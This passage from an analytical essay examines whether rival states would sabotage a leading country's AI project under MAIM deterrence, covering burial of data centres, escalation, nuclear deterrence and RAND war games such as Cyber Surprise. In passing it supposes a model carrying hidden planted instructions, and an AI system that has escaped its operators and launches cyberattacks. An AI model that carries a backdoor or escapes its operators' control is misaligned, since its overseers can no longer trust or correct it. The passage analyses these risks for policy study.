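The leader could try to make sabotage fail by burying its data centres or by splitting a training run among many sites. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider burial impractical because it would take three to five times as long as normal construction and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground would be difficult, and enlarging it later would be harder still. A buried site would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers, and a rival could sabotage it during construction. The three suggest that states agree not to build such defences, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972.

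But at least one government is responding to physical threats. The UAE plans to spread out its AI campus and put some halls underground. Delaney replies that AI computing is still concentrated in a few places and that moving it would take time, during which China might catch up.

Delaney also says China could plant hidden instructions in an American model, or merely claim to have done so. The United States might then be afraid to use the model for military work, and without that work it could not gain a decisive advantage. Making a false claim takes almost no effort, but the United States would soon learn to discount such claims if China made them often.

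Successfully protecting an AI project could make the laggard more dangerous to everyone else. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that a rival that can't reach the project could threaten assets unrelated to AI, long before the project is running. The proposal therefore gives the desperate-laggard prediction a plausible mechanism, in which a rival attacks other targets because sabotage no longer works.

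Delaney accordingly lists weaker cybersecurity among the policies that a supporter of MAIM might favour. If an AI project's security stayed below level five on the five-level scale, China could stop the project by hacking instead of bombing. But *Superintelligence Strategy* also proposes keeping dangerous models away from terrorists and rogue states, which is harder if security is weak enough to let Chinese saboteurs in. Weak security would also make it easier to catch up by theft.

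### The risk of escalation

China has good reason to fear American retaliation, especially for an attack on American soil. Nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars. Because AI data centres are closely tied to the economy and the armed forces, the United States might see a strike on one as the start of a wider attack.

Supporters of MAIM answer that China wouldn't begin with missiles. Governments already tolerate a great deal of hacking, and each escalation would leave time to negotiate. Gradual pressure would also help convince Washington that China was serious. Delaney thinks this might otherwise be difficult because China has issued many "final warnings" without following through. If the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan, an attack on AI data centres would seem less extraordinary.

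Whether the United States would back down depends on what it thinks it is giving up. Delaney argues that the American public cares little about dominance but would care a lot about avoiding nuclear war. Both countries could survive as great powers if they agreed to slow down. But hawks might see a settlement as surrender, and the prospect of lasting dominance might tempt a government to take more risk.

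A settlement would be easier if China accepted limits too. Delaney expects the United States to escalate if China sabotages American AI while racing ahead with its own AI. But if China is frightened enough to attack, it may also be willing to restrict itself, in which case sabotage would be a way to bargain. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) similarly argues that human-level AI could increase the risk of war but also give the two countries reasons to cooperate, because neither can handle misuse by terrorists or runaway AI agents alone.

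The danger of escalation is also an argument against racing. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has proposed a government project to build superintelligence, modeled on the Manhattan Project. *Superintelligence Strategy* objects that satellites would easily spot the project's site and that China would not wait for it to succeed. Even if the project stayed under control and produced no decisive weapon, Beijing could see it as a bid for domination. The paper calls extreme escalation the typical outcome, but this is a judgement that is not based on a record of similar projects.

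### What nuclear weapons stop a leader from doing

The fear that motivates MAIM and the fear of carrying it out both depend on nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* distinguishes two kinds of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", the leader could use new cyberweapons or drones to overpower its rivals in most ways, but the rivals could still threaten nuclear retaliation. With a "strategic monopoly", they could no longer make that threat.

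Delaney doubts that superintelligence would quickly deliver a monopoly, because a country can keep the computers that control its nuclear weapons disconnected from outside networks, which makes them hard to hack. He expects that more exotic schemes, such as sending tiny drones to jam missile launchers, would still leave dozens of warheads ready for use.

A rough calculation shows how few warheads a leader's first strike could safely miss. Suppose a rival has 600 warheads, about as many as China, and an AI-guided first strike destroys 95% of them. Thirty are left, and if missile defences stop 80% of those, six get through. Few governments would accept the destruction of six of their cities in exchange for supremacy. To bring the expected number getting through below one with the same defences, the strike would have to destroy more than 99% of the arsenal, and the leader couldn't rehearse it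 beforehand.

The opposing argument is that a large lead could weaken each part of this protection. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes AI that locates submarines throughout the ocean, pinpoints mobile missile launchers, deceives commanders about what is happening, and makes missile defence work. Together, such systems might reach the 99% that none would reach alone. But someone would have to build and deploy them, and rivals could respond by adding warheads. A lead of several months would probably be too short, but several years might be enough.

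If China trusts its nuclear forces to survive, it has less to fear from American AI and less reason to sabotage it. The American nuclear arsenal also gives China a strong reason not to try. Sabotage becomes most likely if China believes, rightly or wrongly, that the American lead in AI is about to defeat its nuclear deterrent, because it would then want to act while it still could.

A leader that could defeat its rival might still choose not to try. Delaney distinguishes an advantage large enough to ensure victory from one large enough to win with little sacrifice. If defeating China meant risking the loss of cities or diverting resources from a booming economy, the United States might leave China alone. China would still have to trust the United States to keep making that choice.

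### RAND's Cyber Surprise exercise

In 2025 RAND ran Cyber Surprise, an exercise that put American players in the position of a country that finds itself behind in AI. It belongs to a series about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people at most tasks. In each exercise, players act as the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the American president in emergencies, and face a crisis that is also a sign of where AI is heading.

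The newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes six war-game sessions played by RAND analysts, outside experts and, in some sessions, former senior national-security officials. In the scenario, American intelligence discovers that China has an AI system called LING MAO that can analyse, write and repair software. China starts fixing the flaws in its networks faster than anyone has before, and American spies lose access they have had for years.

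Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturing, banks and telecommunications. Others disrupt Taiwan just before a typhoon that threatens its chip production. The evidence suggests that the Chinese government is responsible but does not prove it. The attacker could also be an AI system that has escaped its operators, or someone taking advantage of the confusion.

Many players wanted to respond aggressively by sabotaging LING MAO or using the remaining access to Chinese networks before it disappeared. Some suggested acquiring the model through an intelligence operation. Several described the choice as "use-it-or-lose-it". They feared a lasting change in the balance of power more than a temporary setback, and thought that danger could justify risking retaliation.

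These are sabotage and copying, two of the responses one might expect from a laggard. The players were mainly concerned with China's system and their own shrinking access, so the exercise offers less support for the idea that a laggard would attack unrelated targets.

The players also had little idea how good LING MAO was or how far comparable American models had progressed, which supports the observability critique. They wanted aggressive action without knowing who had attacked them, so poor information doesn't necessarily make people cautious.

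The exercise can't show that the gap caused this aggression, because the scenario also included cyberattacks. A country under attack may want to hit back even if it is ahead. To separate the two effects, RAND would have to run one version with the Chinese system but no attacks, and another with the attacks but no Chinese lead.

There are other reasons for caution. The players were Americans imagining a sudden loss of their country's advantage, and a government that has always been behind may react more calmly. The players were advising an imaginary president, so they faced no real consequences if their advice started a war. There were only six sessions, and people who attend an exercise about an AI emergency may take such emergencies more seriously than most officials do.

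RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* draws on feedback from players in 26 games held between June 2025 and February 2026. It concentrates on the plans and abilities that players thought governments would need. For example, players in Cyber Surprise, one of the five scenarios, repeatedly asked for plans to protect infrastructure and work with allies. RAND didn't design the games mainly to predict behaviour.

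### Other war games

In another exercise in the series, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), players who saw an advantage in being first to AGI urged a more aggressive response than their colleagues did, although all of them faced the same scenario. This fits Delaney's first premise, that a rival acts only if it expects the lead to matter. But it is only an association, since people with hawkish views might both believe in a first-mover advantage and prefer aggression.

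RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games in which China inflames American anger about AI and job losses, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. RAND wrote those attacks into the scenario, so they are not evidence that anyone would choose sabotage. The games are more useful as evidence about attribution, because players had trouble distinguishing protest, foreign influence, hacking and physical attack, and struggled to decide who was responsible in time to respond. In the earlier misuse formula, this difficulty would lower *s* and make an attack more attractive.

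A war game's results also depend on who plays the rival. For *Red Kraken*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, brought together members of two House committees in July 2026 to play the American government. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played the Chinese government. An agent trained on past operations will probably tend to repeat them, so it is a poor guide to how China would react to something new. The exercise was also about a crisis over Taiwan, not a lead in AI.

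*Intelligence Rising* is the longest-running of these games, with players taking the roles of governments and AI companies as the technology advances. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who had overseen 43 games in four years. It concludes that AI races are destabilising and that international cooperation is crucial for avoiding catastrophe. Forty-three games is a lot for this kind of work, but facilitators' recollections can't establish how much more often a trailing team attacks than a leading one. The game's rules also reflect its designers' ideas about which actions are possible and what they achieve.

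RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game that addresses the question much more directly. It is designed to study when competitors would use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival's AI, and how their beliefs about the pace of progress affect the risks they take. RAND presents its findings from the early games as initial observations and hypotheses. A firmer test would vary only the size of the lead and compare how many attacks teams launch when it is small and when it is large.

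The nearest real event to Cyber Surprise is the release of Claude Mythos, with the countries' roles reversed. Anthropic let selected partners fix their software first, which could have cut off some of Chinese hackers' access, but there is no public evidence that China sabotaged the company. Successful sabotage might remain secret, and unlike the players in the game, China did not face a week of attacks on its banks and factories. Still, the Chinese government's known response was much calmer than the American players' response.
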